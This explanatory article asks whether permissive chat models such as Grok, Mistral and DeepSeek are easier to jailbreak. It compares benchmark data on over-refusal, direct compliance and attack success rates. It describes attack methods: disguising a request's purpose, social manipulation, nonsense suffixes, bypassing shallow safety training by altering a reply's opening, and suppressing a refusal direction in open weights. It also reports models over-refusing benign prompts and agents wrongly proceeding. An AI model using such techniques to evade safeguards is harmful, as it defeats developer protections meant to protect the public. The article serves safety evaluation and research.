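# Permissive chat models and jailbreak resistance: does refusing less make a model easier to break?

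## What a refusal policy is and what a jailbreak test measures

A chat model is a large language model that a developer has trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Nearly all developers want their models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is a way of asking that gets the model to answer a request it would refuse if the user made it directly.

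Models vary widely in how much they refuse, and three developers are most relevant to whether refusing less makes a model easier to jailbreak. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also trades as SpaceXAI, trains its Grok models to refuse requests with clear criminal intent and answer most others. Mistral, a French company, lets anyone download the parameters of many of its models and leaves much of the moderation to whoever deploys them. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, announced no permissive policy for its January 2025 model R1, but nearly every attack that some testers tried on it succeeded.

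A model that refuses little might do badly on a jailbreak test for three reasons. The permissive policy itself could make the model easier to break. The developer may have done the safety work badly, which can happen under any policy. The test may also count an answer as a break when the developer meant the model to give it. All three could apply at once, in different amounts for different models, and almost any mixture of them could produce the same jailbreak score.

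### How a chat model comes to refuse

Most refusals come from refusal training, in which developers take a model that has learned to predict text and teach it to decline certain requests. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes a recent version with two main steps. xAI first fine-tunes the model on examples that reason about the refusal policy, then applies reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses, on a mix of harmful and benign queries. Without the benign queries, the model could get full reward by refusing everything.

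A system prompt is a set of instructions that the deployer places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. It does not change the model's parameters, so the deployer can add or remove it at will. Mistral's *Safe Prompt* documentation describes one that deployers could turn on with a single setting. Mistral has since deprecated it in favour of filters.

Filters are separate programs, often small models, that check a request before it reaches the chat model or an answer before it reaches the user. Attackers can get past these too. According to the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), xAI's input filter for restricted biology missed 3% of direct requests and 20% of those with an added attack. Developers also monitor accounts for patterns of misuse.

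A commercial product may combine several of these layers. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) lists safety training, system prompts and, in some of the places where people use the model, filters for the most severe harms. A test result for "Grok" therefore depends on which layers were active where the tester accessed the model. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model. The downloaded copy keeps its refusal training but lacks the filters and monitoring that run on the developer's servers, so testing it measures little besides the training.

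### The policy and the safeguards

A refusal policy is the developer's set of rules for which requests a model should decline. Safeguards are the technical measures that enforce it, such as training, system prompts, filters and monitoring. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes the same distinction, calling the company's public rulebook for model behaviour "an interface, not an implementation". OpenAI also concedes that its models do not fully follow the rulebook, because training lags behind revisions, cannot cover every situation, and may generalise to new cases in unintended ways. A model can therefore comply with requests that it should decline under a strict policy.

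Some products separate the policy from the classifier that applies it. With Mistral's Shieldstral, a developer writes the policy as a question in ordinary language and a classifier returns yes or no, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mistral introduces Shieldstral to provide lightweight policy-aware moderation for AI models* (2026). A developer could give the same classifier a lax or a strict policy, and how accurately it applies either one is a separate question.

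xAI's policy is narrow by design. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) sets out a "basic refusal policy", under which models decline requests that show clear intent to commit crimes risking severe harm to others. A request with murky intent, or one whose harm is minor, falls outside that wording, though xAI applies heightened safeguards in some areas such as biological weapons. Permissive by design, then, describes a model whose developer chose a narrow refusal policy, or none, as a feature.

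Mistral's arrangement is harder to classify because the deployer chooses what to filter. According to Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* documentation, a deployer can attach filters to each request, set a threshold for each category of content, or switch a category off. These filters apply only if the deployer attaches them.

A model can also refuse little because nobody trained it to refuse. In a test, it may look just like a model that is permissive by design, since both answer most of the harmful requests. To look for a difference, a tester can request the few things the developer prohibited. A model that is permissive by design should still refuse these if its safeguards work.

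### Why developers loosen their policies

Developers have good reason to want fewer refusals, because models sometimes decline harmless requests. This is called over-refusal, and testers measure it as the share of benign prompts that a model refuses. The classic example is refusing to tell a programmer how to kill a thread in Python, which means stopping part of a running program. Developers may also want fewer refusals on principle, to protect intellectual freedom. When OpenAI revised its rulebook, it included a section on intellectual freedom alongside a list meant to cover every reason for refusing.

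If permissiveness itself causes vulnerability, perhaps because the model learns to refuse only when the signs of danger are stronger, then every such loosening makes the model less secure. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence for this. It tested 26 models on 500 adversarial prompts about weapons, terrorism and crime, each paired with a benign prompt on a similar subject. Models that refused more of the benign prompts tended to give less dangerous answers to the adversarial ones. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score, 14.1 out of 100, and refused the most benign prompts, 21.8%. Its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused far fewer benign prompts and had a markedly higher risk score.

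The trade-off between refusals and risk varies widely between models, though. OpenAI's o1 refused only 5.2% of the benign prompts, a quarter of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share, and had a risk score of 21.7. *aiXamine* (2026) scores over-refusal and robustness separately, with higher numbers better on both. Between Grok 3 and Grok 4, the over-refusal score fell from 94.4 to 88.3 while the robustness score rose from 66.3 to 70.3. That fits a trade-off, but the two models differ in many ways besides their refusals.

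Knight and colleagues also never gave the models the harmful requests directly, without an attack. Their results therefore can't show whether the attacks worked more often on Claude 3.7 Sonnet or whether it would have answered more of those requests anyway. Telling these apart requires measuring how often each model answers the same requests without an attack.

### Four numbers

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, starts its jailbreak tests from prompts that models refuse when asked plainly, because a jailbreak has to overcome a refusal. In practice no set of prompts gets a refusal from every model, so the consortium also measures how often models respond unsafely without an attack. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful prompts to eight open-weight models, first unaltered and then reworked by known single-turn attacks,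 which each fit in one message. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.1% to 18.7%.

Paired testing of this kind gives two rates, and two more follow by arithmetic.

- The direct compliance rate, D, is the share of the harmful requests that the model answers when asked directly.
- The attack success rate (ASR), A, is the share of those requests that it answers under attack.
- The lift is A − D. Maple and colleagues call it the Resilience Gap.
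- The break rate is (A − D) / (1 − D). Of the requests the model refused directly, it is the share that the attack unlocked.

The break rate formula assumes that the model still answers under attack everything it answers directly. A is then D plus the fraction of requests that the model refuses directly but answers under attack. Subtracting D leaves that fraction, and dividing by 1 − D expresses it as a share of the direct refusals.

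Now take two invented models and 100 harmful requests. Under attack, each answers 90.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Direct compliance rate, D | 80% | 0% |
| Attack success rate, A | 90% | 90% |
| Lift, A − D | 10 points | 90 points |
| Break rate | 50% | 90% |

Model P answered 80 of 100 requests before any attack, and the attack broke 10 of its 20 refusals. Model Q refused all 100, and the attack broke 90 of those refusals. Both models get a headline figure of 90%, but P's refusals held up much better, since the attack broke only half of them. The headline figure may be enough for someone who only wants to know how many requests P will answer under attack, but it is close to useless for finding out whether a permissive policy weakens the remaining refusals.

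The lift can mislead in the other direction, by making P look more resistant than it is. P's lift cannot exceed 20 points, because P refused only 20 requests before the attack. If the attack had broken 18 of those refusals, P's break rate would have matched Q's 90%, but its lift would have been 18 points against Q's 90. Maple and colleagues say of their own results that a high baseline leaves less room for an increase.

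### Where the arithmetic can go wrong

Three of the eight real models that Maple and colleagues tested, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, violated the assumption by giving fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. A model may recognise the form of an attack and refuse for that reason alone, or it may not understand the reworked request. The automated judge may also have misread some disguised answers. The benchmark results do not show which of these happened.

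xAI reports something similar for Grok 4.1. In its reasoning mode the model answered 7% of harmful requests directly and 2% with a jailbreak added. This is a second counterexample if both figures cover the same requests. xAI also describes the jailbreak test as a check on whether attacks unlock requests the model had previously refused, and on that reading the 2% might already be a break rate.

This matters a lot for a permissive model. Suppose that Model P, under attack, answers only 72 of the 80 requests it had answered directly, because the odd phrasing causes it to refuse the other eight. Its total is still 90, so the attack must have broken 18 of the 20 original refusals. The true break rate is therefore 90%, the same as Q's, but the formula still gives 50%. The error grows with D, so the correction is least reliable for the most permissive models, which need it most. Avoiding the error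 requires tracking each request individually and counting how many of the refused ones the attack unlocked, which cannot be done from published averages.

The measured success rate of direct requests depends on how many times each request is sent and how the answers are judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent requests to models 100 times each without any attack. The success rate was 50% under a strict automated judge and 100% under one that only looked for keywords. If a test allows one direct try but many tries with an attack, some of the successes counted for the attack would have come from repeating the direct request.

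The break rates of P and Q also cover different sets of refused requests. Model P's 20 may be the most serious requests in the test, the ones on which its developer trained hardest, whereas Q's 100 include many milder ones. Break rates clearly vary by subject. The formula gives a rate of about 15% for violent crimes and about 2% for suicide and self-harm when applied to Maple and colleagues' pooled figures for the same eight models. A fair comparison of P and Q would use only the requests that both refuse.

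### Which comparisons would separate the explanations

Policy and safeguards can in principle vary independently, which gives four combinations. The grid below uses hypothetical models to show the pattern one would expect if the strength of the safeguards alone determined how well refusals hold.

| | Weak safeguards | Strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow policy | Few refusals, easily broken | Few refusals, which mostly hold |
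| Broad policy | Refusals patchy and easily broken | Many refusals, which mostly hold |

D alone is not enough to classify a model, because a high D could mean either a narrow refusal policy or a broad one that the developer failed to train into the model. To tell which, one has to read what the developer intended the model to refuse and then check whether the model refuses it.

A comparison within a column tests the first explanation. The safeguards stay fixed while the refusal policy narrows, and if the break rate rises on requests that both versions still refuse, permissiveness itself makes a model easier to break. A comparison within a row tests the second explanation. The policy stays fixed while the developer adds better refusal training or a filter, and a large fall in the break rate would point to engineering. Testing the scoring explanation requires no new attacks. Researchers can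 use the developer's own rules to rescore the answers already collected and see how much of the gap between models remains.

Ideally, each comparison would use a single model and change one thing about it. Grok and a stricter company's model differ in policy, training data, filters and underlying capability. If developers with narrow refusal policies also tend to spend less on safeguards, most real models will fall in two opposite corners of the grid, where the first two explanations predict the same result. The informative cases are in the other two corners, where a model either refuses little but resists jailbreaks on what it does refuse, or was meant by its developer to refuse a lot but is still easy to jailbreak.

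## The case that a permissive policy makes a model easier to jailbreak

The argument is that jailbreaks work by making a forbidden request look acceptable, and that a permissive model accepts more requests that look borderline. An attacker therefore needs to disguise a forbidden request less to get it past a permissive model. If this is right, a permissive policy adds some vulnerability no matter how carefully the developer trains the model.

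### Do attacks work by disguise?

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) tested 24 models on requests to extract personal data from medical and legal documents, keeping the kinds of personal data the same and varying how the request was framed. On average, the models leaked data 14.9% of the time when the request looked like a database query and 93.9% of the time when it looked like a routine rewriting job. For GPT-5, the figures were 0% and 93.4%.

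Knight and colleagues found a related pattern when they sorted the adversarial prompts in FORTRESS by tactic. Psychological and social manipulation worked best across the models, and changing the style and language of a request worked worst. Attackers apparently gain more by changing a request's apparent purpose than by changing its wording.

Some automated attacks add text that means nothing to a human reader but makes the model more likely to answer. This text isn't a disguise in the ordinary sense, but the premise can still cover these attacks if "look acceptable" means "look acceptable to the model". That reading makes the premise harder to refute but less informative, since any attack that works then counts as a disguise.

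### Two ways to narrow a policy

The second premise is true almost by definition, but a developer can narrow a policy in two ways. The developer can drop whole subjects from the list of things to refuse, which reduces the model's coverage (how much of a harmful domain it refuses when asked directly). The developer can also raise the threshold, which is how suspicious a request must look before the model refuses it.

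A permissive policy makes harmful requests easier to disguise only if it raises the threshold for refusal. A model that answers plain questions about picking locks is no easier to fool about nerve agents, provided its threshold for nerve agents hasn't changed. (Training a model to refuse less on one subject might make it refuse less on others, but controlled experiments would have to test that.) xAI's published policy seems both to narrow the range of harms it covers, by confining refusals to severe ones, and to raise the threshold, by requiring clear criminal intent. Its heightened safeguards for biological weapons have the opposite effect in that one area.

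### A model of the threshold

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates how well someone tells two things apart from how readily they report one of them. Applied to refusals, it assumes that the model gives each request a suspicion score. Scores for benign requests follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores for disguised harmful requests follow one with mean d and the same standard deviation. The model refuses any request that scores above a threshold c.

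The distance d is the model's discrimination, or how well it tells disguised harmful requests from harmless ones. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, two formulas follow:

- share of benign requests refused = 1 − Φ(c)
- share of disguised harmful requests answered = Φ(c − d)

| Discrimination, d | Threshold, c | Benign requests refused | Disguised harmful requests answered |
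|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 2 | 2.3% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 1 | 15.9% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

With d = 2, moving the threshold from 1 to 2 eliminates most over-refusals but triples the rate of harmful answers. With d = 4, the same move has the same benefit, but the rate of harmful answers rises by only about two percentage points. So the argument that permissiveness makes jailbreaking easier is sound within this model, but the effect is small when the chat model is very good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

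In the same setup, raising the threshold raises the break rate, the share of directly refused requests that an attack unlocks. Suppose that harmful requests score 4 on average when put plainly and 2 when disguised. At a threshold of 1, the model answers 0.1% of them directly and 15.9% under attack, for a break rate of about 16%. At a threshold of 2, it answers 2.3% directly and 50% under attack, for a break rate of about 49%. The attacker also needs less disguise to bring the average request down to the threshold, two units instead of three.

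To a first approximation, policy moves c and engineering raises d. One important exception is a model that was never trained to refuse, which has a high threshold even though its developer didn't choose one.

### Evidence that instructions move the threshold

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested the approximation on 13 models. They sent each model the same safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of system prompt, written at three levels of explicitness. Some prompts urged the model to answer directly, and others urged it to refuse anything harmful. They used the refusals to calculate d and the criterion, which is the threshold measured from the midpoint between the two distributions. A lower criterion means the model refuses more readily.

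All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that urged refusal than under prompts that urged answering. The average criterion was 0.30 with the prompts urging refusal and 0.55 with those urging answering. At a discrimination of 2.4, close to the study's average, moving the criterion from 0.30 to 0.55 would raise harmful answers from roughly 18% to 26% and lower refusals of safe requests from about 7% to 4%. More explicit instructions also lowered the criterion, but discrimination was almost the same at all three levels of explicitness (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41).

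Discrimination depended mostly on the model. The lowest estimates were 0.98 and 1.18, for two models that DeepSeek made by training existing Llama and Qwen models on R1's outputs. The highest was 4.08, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it is uncertain because Gupta and Tanwisuth gave the three proprietary models only 28 to 30 requests each. They also tested no jailbreaks, so their d measures how well a model separates safe from unsafe requests when nobody is trying to fool it. A system prompt is also a weaker intervention than training, which might well affect both quantities.

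Developers seem to change both discrimination and the criterion between releases. *AgentAbstain* (2026) applies the same measures to AI agents that have to recognise when they should not act. This task differs from refusing harmful requests but has the same structure. Between two generations of DeepSeek models, discrimination barely moved (1.27 to 1.32) while the criterion shifted towards acting (0.49 to 0.76). Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the criterion shifted by a similar amount (0.13 to 0.47), but discrimination also rose (1.37 to 1.78).

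Converting these figures back into error rates makes the difference clearer. DeepSeek's newer generation would stop needlessly about 8% of the time instead of 13%, and would wrongly go ahead 54% of the time instead of 44%. GPT-5.5 would stop needlessly 9% of the time instead of 21%, and would wrongly go ahead 34% of the time instead of 29%. OpenAI reduced needless stops by more than twice as many percentage points as DeepSeek, with half the increase in wrongly going ahead.

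### The FORTRESS results

The best-known evidence for a trade-off between permissiveness and resistance to attack comes from FORTRESS, published in June 2025 by Knight and colleagues at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. Experienced human testers probed models from several developers, then wrote the 500 public adversarial prompts. The benign counterpart to a prompt might ask for the history of a crime rather than a plan to repeat it.

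Each adversarial prompt has its own rubric of four to seven yes-or-no questions about the model's answer, such as whether it names specific materials for a weapon. Three language models answer every question, and the majority decides. An answer's harm score is the share of questions that get a "yes", and a model's risk score is the average over all 500 prompts. The automated judges agreed with human judges about 89% of the time.

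The leaderboard from Knight and colleagues gives figures for all 26 models and adds a private set of prompts, for a total of 1,010. The rank correlation between risk and over-refusal works out at about −0.78, where −1 would mean that ranking the models by risk gave the exact reverse of ranking them by over-refusal. The five open-weight models that Knight and colleagues report separately have a rank correlation of −0.9, but with only five models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that close to −1 about one time in 24. The testers had not used those five models when developing the prompts, so the models' scores should not reflect attacks tuned to them.

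The table below gives the public-set scores for those five and for three proprietary models. The values in the last two columns are illustrative, and Knight and colleagues did not measure them. These values come from solving the two formulas for c and d, with the risk score treated as the share of harmful requests answered and the over-refusal score as the share of benign requests refused.

| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal | Implied c | Implied d |
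|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8% | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2% | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22.65 | 5.0% | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.98 | 1.2% | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60.41 | 2.4% | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 60.57 | 1.0% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4% | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.6% | 2.5 | 1.7 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score of all 26 models and R1 the highest, but their implied discrimination is almost the same, at about 1.85 for Claude and 1.74 for R1. Nearly all of the difference between them is in the threshold. If these estimates are taken at face value, R1 with Claude's threshold would have a risk score of about 17 instead of 78, and would refuse a fifth of the benign prompts. This supports the permissiveness argument about as strongly as any result could. The two Llama models also fit the argument,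 with similar discrimination, different thresholds and a twofold difference in risk.

The estimate is crude, though. A risk score of 50 could mean that a model fully answered half of the prompts or that it gave half-useful answers to all of them, and the score resembles a share of requests answered only in the first case. A weaker model may get a lower risk score because its answers are vague. The normal distributions and their equal spread are assumptions.

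R1's figures are especially uncertain because its threshold is estimated from only three refusals. It refused one of 132 benign prompts on political violence, two of 188 on crime and none of 180 on chemical, explosive and other weapons. Three refusals in 500 is 0.60%, so the 0.06 in the paper's abstract must be a mistake. The mistake matters because 0.06% would put R1's discrimination at about 2.5, level with o1's. Even with the correct count, sampling error alone gives a range of about 1.3 to 2.3, so R1 might discriminate much worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet or somewhat better.

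There is also the question of what put R1's threshold so high. The correlation can't tell a deliberate choice from low effort on safety.

### The same trade-off without attacks

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) had earlier found an even stronger correlation, in *OR-Bench*. They used a language model to rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones that still sound alarming, and selected about 1,000 that several leading models refused. They sent these and a set of toxic prompts to 32 models from eight families. Across the models, the rank correlation between refusal rates for toxic and safe prompts was 0.89.

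Successive releases of GPT-3.5 Turbo show the trade-off best. The March 2023 version refused 57.4% of the difficult safe prompts, the June version 38.4% and the January 2024 version 12.7%. The January 2024 version also refused only 62% of the toxic prompts. Mistral's models refused between 10% and 14% of the safe prompts and answered about 20% more of the toxic ones than Claude models did. When Cui and colleagues added a system prompt asking for helpful and safe answers, all four models they tried it on refused more prompts of both kinds, but in very different proportions. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about 35% more toxic prompts and 55% more safe ones, while Mistral Large refused about 20% more toxic prompts and only 10% more safe ones.

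OR-Bench supports the second premise by showing that models which accept more borderline requests also accept more plainly harmful ones. But these were direct requests, so the results don't show whether jailbreaks would overcome these models' remaining refusals more easily. A model that refuses 62% of toxic prompts might still refuse all of those prompts under attack, or none of them.

Cui and colleagues tested several jailbreak defences on two models with the same prompts. Most of the defences made the models refuse more of both the toxic and the safe prompts, which suggests that some of the apparent protection comes from a lower threshold for refusing.

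The pattern still held in 2026. Across their 24 models, Deniz and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.836 between safety on harmful prompts and over-refusal on benign ones. About half of their 1,768 harmful prompts are variants that alter the surface of a request but keep its intent, so the test falls between direct requests and attacks. Grok 4 answered 99.6% of the benign prompts and responded safely to 68.6% of the harmful ones. At the other end of the range, Claude 3.5 answered 67.8% of the benign prompts and responded safely to 99.3% of the harmful ones.

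### Models that break the pattern

A rank correlation of −0.78 allows many exceptions, and some are large. On the FORTRESS leaderboard, o1 and Llama 4 Maverick both refused about 5% of the benign prompts, but o1 had a risk score of 19.4 and Maverick 40.1. Gemini 1.5 Flash refused 4.5% and had a risk score of 50.6.

Risk scores vary just as widely among the models that refuse least. Claude 4 Opus, run with extended reasoning, refused 1.9% of benign prompts and had a risk score of 24.8. GPT-4o refused 1.7% and scored 47.2, and the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 1.6% and scored 61.7. Permissiveness alone therefore can't determine vulnerability, because these models have nearly the same refusal rate but risk scores up to 37 points apart. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 13.2% of benign prompts, more than any model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and still had a higher risk score than Claude 4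 Opus.

From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet, over-refusal fell and risk rose, as the threshold argument predicts. Claude 4 Opus, even without extended reasoning, then improved on 3.7 Sonnet in both respects, with over-refusal falling from 4.5% to 2.5% and risk from 38.0 to 27.6. Anthropic had found some way to improve discrimination, or at least to do better on prompts like these. Knight and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's o-series models may be robust because they were trained to reason about the safety rules before answering.

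On OR-Bench, the last GPT-3.5 Turbo and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo each refused 12.7% of the difficult safe prompts, but Cui and colleagues found the GPT-4 family much safer on the toxic prompts.

In SSP-Bench, Claude 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 answered similar shares of the benign prompts, 96.8% and 97.7%, but Claude 4.5 responded safely to 93.2% of the harmful prompts and R1 to 69.9%. These figures warrant some caution because Deniz and colleagues give different rates for the same models in a comparison of automated judges. Some of the differences are very large, such as Gemma 3 27B's safety rate of 85.5% in one place and 13.5% in the other. For Claude 4.5 and R1, the alternative rates are 89.1% and 46.4%, so the gap between them is wider.

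None of these exceptions refutes the threshold argument. The exceptional models probably have a higher d, and each would probably be safer still with a lower c. But because models differ in d, permissiveness alone gives only a rough idea of how a model will fare under attack.

### What HELM Safety measures

Another apparent counterexample comes from HELM Safety, a set of benchmarks run at Stanford. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, tabulated scores from its October 2025 release for several leading models. Higher is better on both of the relevant benchmarks. On XSTest, a common test of over-refusal, every model scored between 0.95 and 0.99. On HarmBench, which consists of harmful requests, scores ranged from 0.40 for Grok 4 to 0.98 for GPT-5, with R1 at 0.47. The models looked almost equally cautious with harmless requests but differed greatly on harmful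 ones, so a refusal threshold seems to explain little of the difference.

Neither benchmark is quite the right measure for this comparison. HarmBench was published with a range of attacks, but Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page states that HELM "prompts each behavior directly". Grok 4's score of 0.40 therefore shows that the model answers many of HarmBench's requests when asked directly, but it doesn't measure how well the model resists jailbreaks.

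XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe prompts that resemble them. A permissive model scores better on the safe prompts and worse on the unsafe ones, so the combined score can stay flat while the refusal threshold changes. Scores also bunch near the top of the scale. Small differences may still be informative, since Deniz and colleagues found that models with higher XSTest scores tended to do worse on the researchers' own safety prompts, with a Kendall rank correlation of −0.51 over ten models.

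Still, Grok 4 and GPT-5 both scored 0.97 on XSTest. Even if Grok 4 lost all of its missing 3% on the unsafe prompts, it could have failed only about 7% of them, compared with a loss of 60% on HarmBench. That gap is hard to explain with a single threshold on a single scale of suspicion, unless XSTest's unsafe prompts look far more blatant than HarmBench's. A simpler explanation is that Grok 4's refusal training covers some subjects better than others, and that HarmBench contains many requests xAI doesn't train it to refuse.

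The first release of *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) contains a more useful comparison. It scored nine models on plain HarmBench requests and again on versions reworked by an automated attack, then reported how far each score fell as a percentage of the plain score. If we read the scores as shares of requests handled safely, that percentage is the break rate.

| Model | Plain score | Score under attack | Approximate break rate |
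|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.981 | 0.879 | 10% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.913 | 0.625 | 32% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.898 | 0.602 | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.849 | 0.765 | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 0.829 | 0.622 | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.727 | 0.630 | 13% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.640 | 0.483 | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.633 | 0.281 | 56% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.451 | 0.314 | 30% |

The break rate doesn't rise steadily down the table, as we would expect if permissiveness weakened the remaining refusals. The rank correlation between answering plain requests and breaking under attack is about 0.27, which is indistinguishable from zero with nine models. Mixtral, an open-weight Mistral model, did by far the worst on plain requests, but its remaining refusals held up about as well as those of Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo, which did well on plain requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B scored nearly the same on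 plain requests but had very different break rates.

This test is small, and its attack is poorly suited to the question. The attack adds text that is meaningless to people, which does little to disguise a request. The threshold for refusing might matter more against attacks that make a request look innocent. The scores are also averages of graded answers, and Mixtral may have refused only the most blatant requests, which one would expect any model to keep refusing.

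## The case that weak safety engineering is the cause

The rival explanation is that jailbreak resistance depends on how much a developer invests in enforcing its policy, whether that policy is narrow or broad. One developer could prohibit only help with biological weapons, train its model thoroughly to refuse such requests, and add filters. Another could prohibit a hundred subjects but train its model only briefly to refuse them and add no other safeguards. On this view, the second model will be easier to jailbreak even though it refuses far more. A narrow policy may even be easier to enforce, because the developer can spend its whole safety budget on a few subjects.

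If weak safety engineering is the cause, refusals must be able to fail for reasons unrelated to what a model's policy allows, and researchers have found several such reasons.

### How refusals fail under an unchanged policy

A model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Qi and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens, and they call such training shallow. Researchers measure this by comparing the safety-trained model with a version without that training at each position in the reply. If the two models give token w the probabilities p(w) and q(w), their Kullback–Leibler divergence is the sum of p(w) log(p(w)/q(w)) over all possible tokens. With shallow training, the divergence is large at the start of the reply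 and close to zero afterwards.

A model with shallow safety training can do well on ordinary tests, because a reply that opens with a refusal usually continues as one. When Qi and colleagues made a model without safety training more likely to open with a refusal, it became about as safe as a safety-trained one. But anything that gets a model with shallow training to open its reply differently removes most of the protection.

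Later work suggests that models' internal states often contain signs of harm even when the models don't refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined those states partway through harmful replies. It reports that the signs became easier to detect as the reply went on, when measured at the right point, and that they could be used to restore the refusal. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow. It proposes having the model assess the request and reach an explicit decision before answering. A developer could adopt either method without changing the rules about what to refuse.

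Refusal may also depend on a single fixed pattern in the numbers that make up a model's internal state. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* makes this claim in its title, where "direction" means such a pattern. If the claim is right, anyone who holds the model's parameters can suppress the pattern.

These weaknesses matter most when there is no filter behind the model, as with a downloaded open-weight model. FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, tests every leading open-weight release. Its co-founder Adam Gleave said in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that breaking one has never taken more than a few hours. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports attack success rates of 98–100% against DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

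### What each layer adds

Layers help because an attack has to get past all of them. xAI's biology filter for Grok 4.1 missed 20% of attacked requests. Suppose the model behind it would answer half of such requests on its own. If the filter and the model fail independently, 10% of the requests get an answer. If the model answers every request the filter misses, 20% do. A second layer helps most when it fails on different attacks from the first.

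An input filter stops openly harmful requests and familiar attacks before they reach the model, but it may miss a disguised request that the chat model can still interpret. Refusal training is the next defense, and developers can strengthen it by training the model to reason about the rules before it answers. An output filter examines the answer, so it can catch harmful content even if the request looked harmless, unless the attack has disguised the answer too.

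Developers can also monitor the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Gleave would choose this layer if he could have only one, because a jailbroken model's reasoning usually still shows what it is about to do. Other monitors read the model's internal states, which takes little compute and is harder to defeat with clever wording. But Gleave warned that several defences that rely on the same internal states may fail together. Account bans are currently weak because resellers make it easy to get a new account.

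Reasoning seems to make a model harder to jailbreak even without a separate monitor. In Cisco's tests of 15 closed models, the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast was about 45 percentage points lower with reasoning switched on. xAI's refusal policy was presumably the same in both modes.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI launched its AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026 to compare developers' safeguards under identical attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested Grok 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests used the developers' own interfaces, so they covered any filters there as well as the models.

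The attacks combined 67 known techniques, most of them from public sources. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500. None of the attacks adapted to a model's replies.

The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each domain had 72 requests, half of them technical questions with no stated intent and half openly harmful. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three quarters of the requests in a domain. To save money, Timm and colleagues tried each attack on eight requests per domain, then on 24 others, and ran the full set only if the attack had worked on at least half of the requests at both stages.

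An attack counted as successful only if three automated checks agreed that the answer complied, was relevant and contained enough of the harmful content on a checklist. Compared with human labels on 600 responses, the checks wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones, so the counts below are probably too low.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
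|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The average cost per universal jailbreak is the amount spent on random attacks against a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they produced, so it depends on the model's price as well as its security. Gemini's average cost is 4.8 times Grok's, but Grok had only 3.5 times as many jailbreaks, so each attack on Gemini must have cost more to test.

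FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a cost of $58 for attacks on Grok that worked in at least one domain. The post wrongly says that the $58 bought an attack that worked in every domain, but Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Grok in biology. The post's figure of $24 for Grok in cyber also appears to be a simple average. Timm and colleagues' more careful estimate for cyber is $206, which discounts near-duplicate attacks and includes the cost of confirming on 103 requests that an attack is reliable. Changing the assumptions behind these estimates changed the dollar amounts a lot but not the order of the models.

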